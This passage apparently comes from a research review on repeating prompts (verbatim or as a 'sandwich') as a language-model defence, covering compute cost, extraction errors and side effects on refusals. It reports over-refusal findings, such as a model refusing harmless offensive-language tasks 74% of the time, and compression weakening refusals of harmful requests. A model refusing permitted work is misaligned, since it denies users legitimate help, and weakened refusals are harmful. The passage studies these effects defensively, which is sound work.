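Verbatim repetition therefore quadruples the attention computation needed to read the prompt, while the sandwich adds about 6% to it. But at this length, most of the computation is done on each token separately, and repetition only doubles that part. By a standard estimate, attention between tokens accounts for about 4% of the computation needed to read the prompt in a model the size of Llama-2-7B, so verbatim repetition makes the total about 2.1 times as large. Attention accounts for a larger share when prompts are much longer.

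Users may not notice the extra work of processing a repeated prompt, because a model processes prompt tokens in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time. Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition did not lengthen answers or measurably slow responses, except on Anthropic's models with very long prompts. They measured speed through commercial services, where network delays and other users' traffic add noise. Zhang and colleagues ran open models and found that average response times changed by no more than 0.16 seconds in any model family, even with the image repeated. For very long prompts, a second copy may not fit in the model's context window.

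The financial cost is small for one prompt but adds up. Akhmedova gives prices of $0.10 to $0.80 per million input tokens for cheaper models. At $0.80, verbatim repetition would add $1,600 to the cost of a million prompts of this size, and the sandwich would add $48.

That comparison leaves out extraction. The model that finds the core request also has to read the full 2,000 tokens, so the sandwich processes about as many input tokens as verbatim repetition. It saves money only if the extracting model is much cheaper than the main one. An extractor that costs $0.10 per million tokens would add $200 for reading the million prompts, plus a little for its output. The main model also has to wait for the extractor to finish, whereas copying a whole prompt is almost instant.

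Extraction can also go wrong on harmless prompts. If a user asks for a summary and a translation, the extractor might return only the first request, and repeating it might lead the model to neglect the second. Leviathan and colleagues suggest using a smaller model to reorder prompts but did not try it, so they report no error rate for this step.

### Side effects on refusals

Nobody appears to have measured how verbatim repetition or the sandwich changes refusals of plain requests, whether harmful or harmless. The accuracy results do not answer this question, and not all of them are encouraging. In Lavrenko's experiment, a second copy made models carry out an instruction more fully, and a second copy of a harmful request might have the same effect.

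Other changes to the input can weaken refusals even without an attacker. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested systems that use an encoder to shorten a prompt before the main model processes it. After compression, models refused harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench less often, while refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero, so testing only safe prompts would have missed the problem. Repetition, unlike compression, removes no information, so it may not have this effect, but the result is a good reason to check.

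The usual concern with a defence is that it will make the model too cautious about harmless requests. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that system prompts emphasising safety led models to refuse harmless requests more often. A sandwich adds no safety instruction, which could be an advantage over a self-reminder.

Even so, the words that introduce a repeated prompt might affect how often a model refuses. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models tended to refuse harmless tasks more often when the prompt did not force them to choose an answer. With a prompt of this kind, Llama-2-13B refused 74% of the time on a task about offensive language. On a task about logical relations between sentences, the wording made little or no difference. A phrase such as "Let me repeat that" could therefore have little effect on most prompts but still change how often models refuse sensitive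 ones.

The added length could also affect refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports unstable refusals in agent tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens. A sandwich adds only 60 tokens to the example prompt, but repeating a long document verbatim could bring a prompt closer to that range.

The type of added text also matters. When Akhmedova padded harmless questions with random tokens, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on one science benchmark fell from 93% to 29%, and on some services the padding appeared to trigger a content filter. A controlled test of the sandwich should therefore use ordinary text as filler, since random tokens could cause refusals by themselves.

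Measuring the side effects would be fairly easy, because it needs no adversarial strings. Researchers could test plain harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous, with the original layout, verbatim repetition and the sandwich. The harmless requests would come from XSTest-Safe, OKTest and ORBench, which *Please refuse to answer me!* uses. Researchers should compare the results request by request, because new refusals of some requests could offset lost refusals of others and leave the average unchanged.
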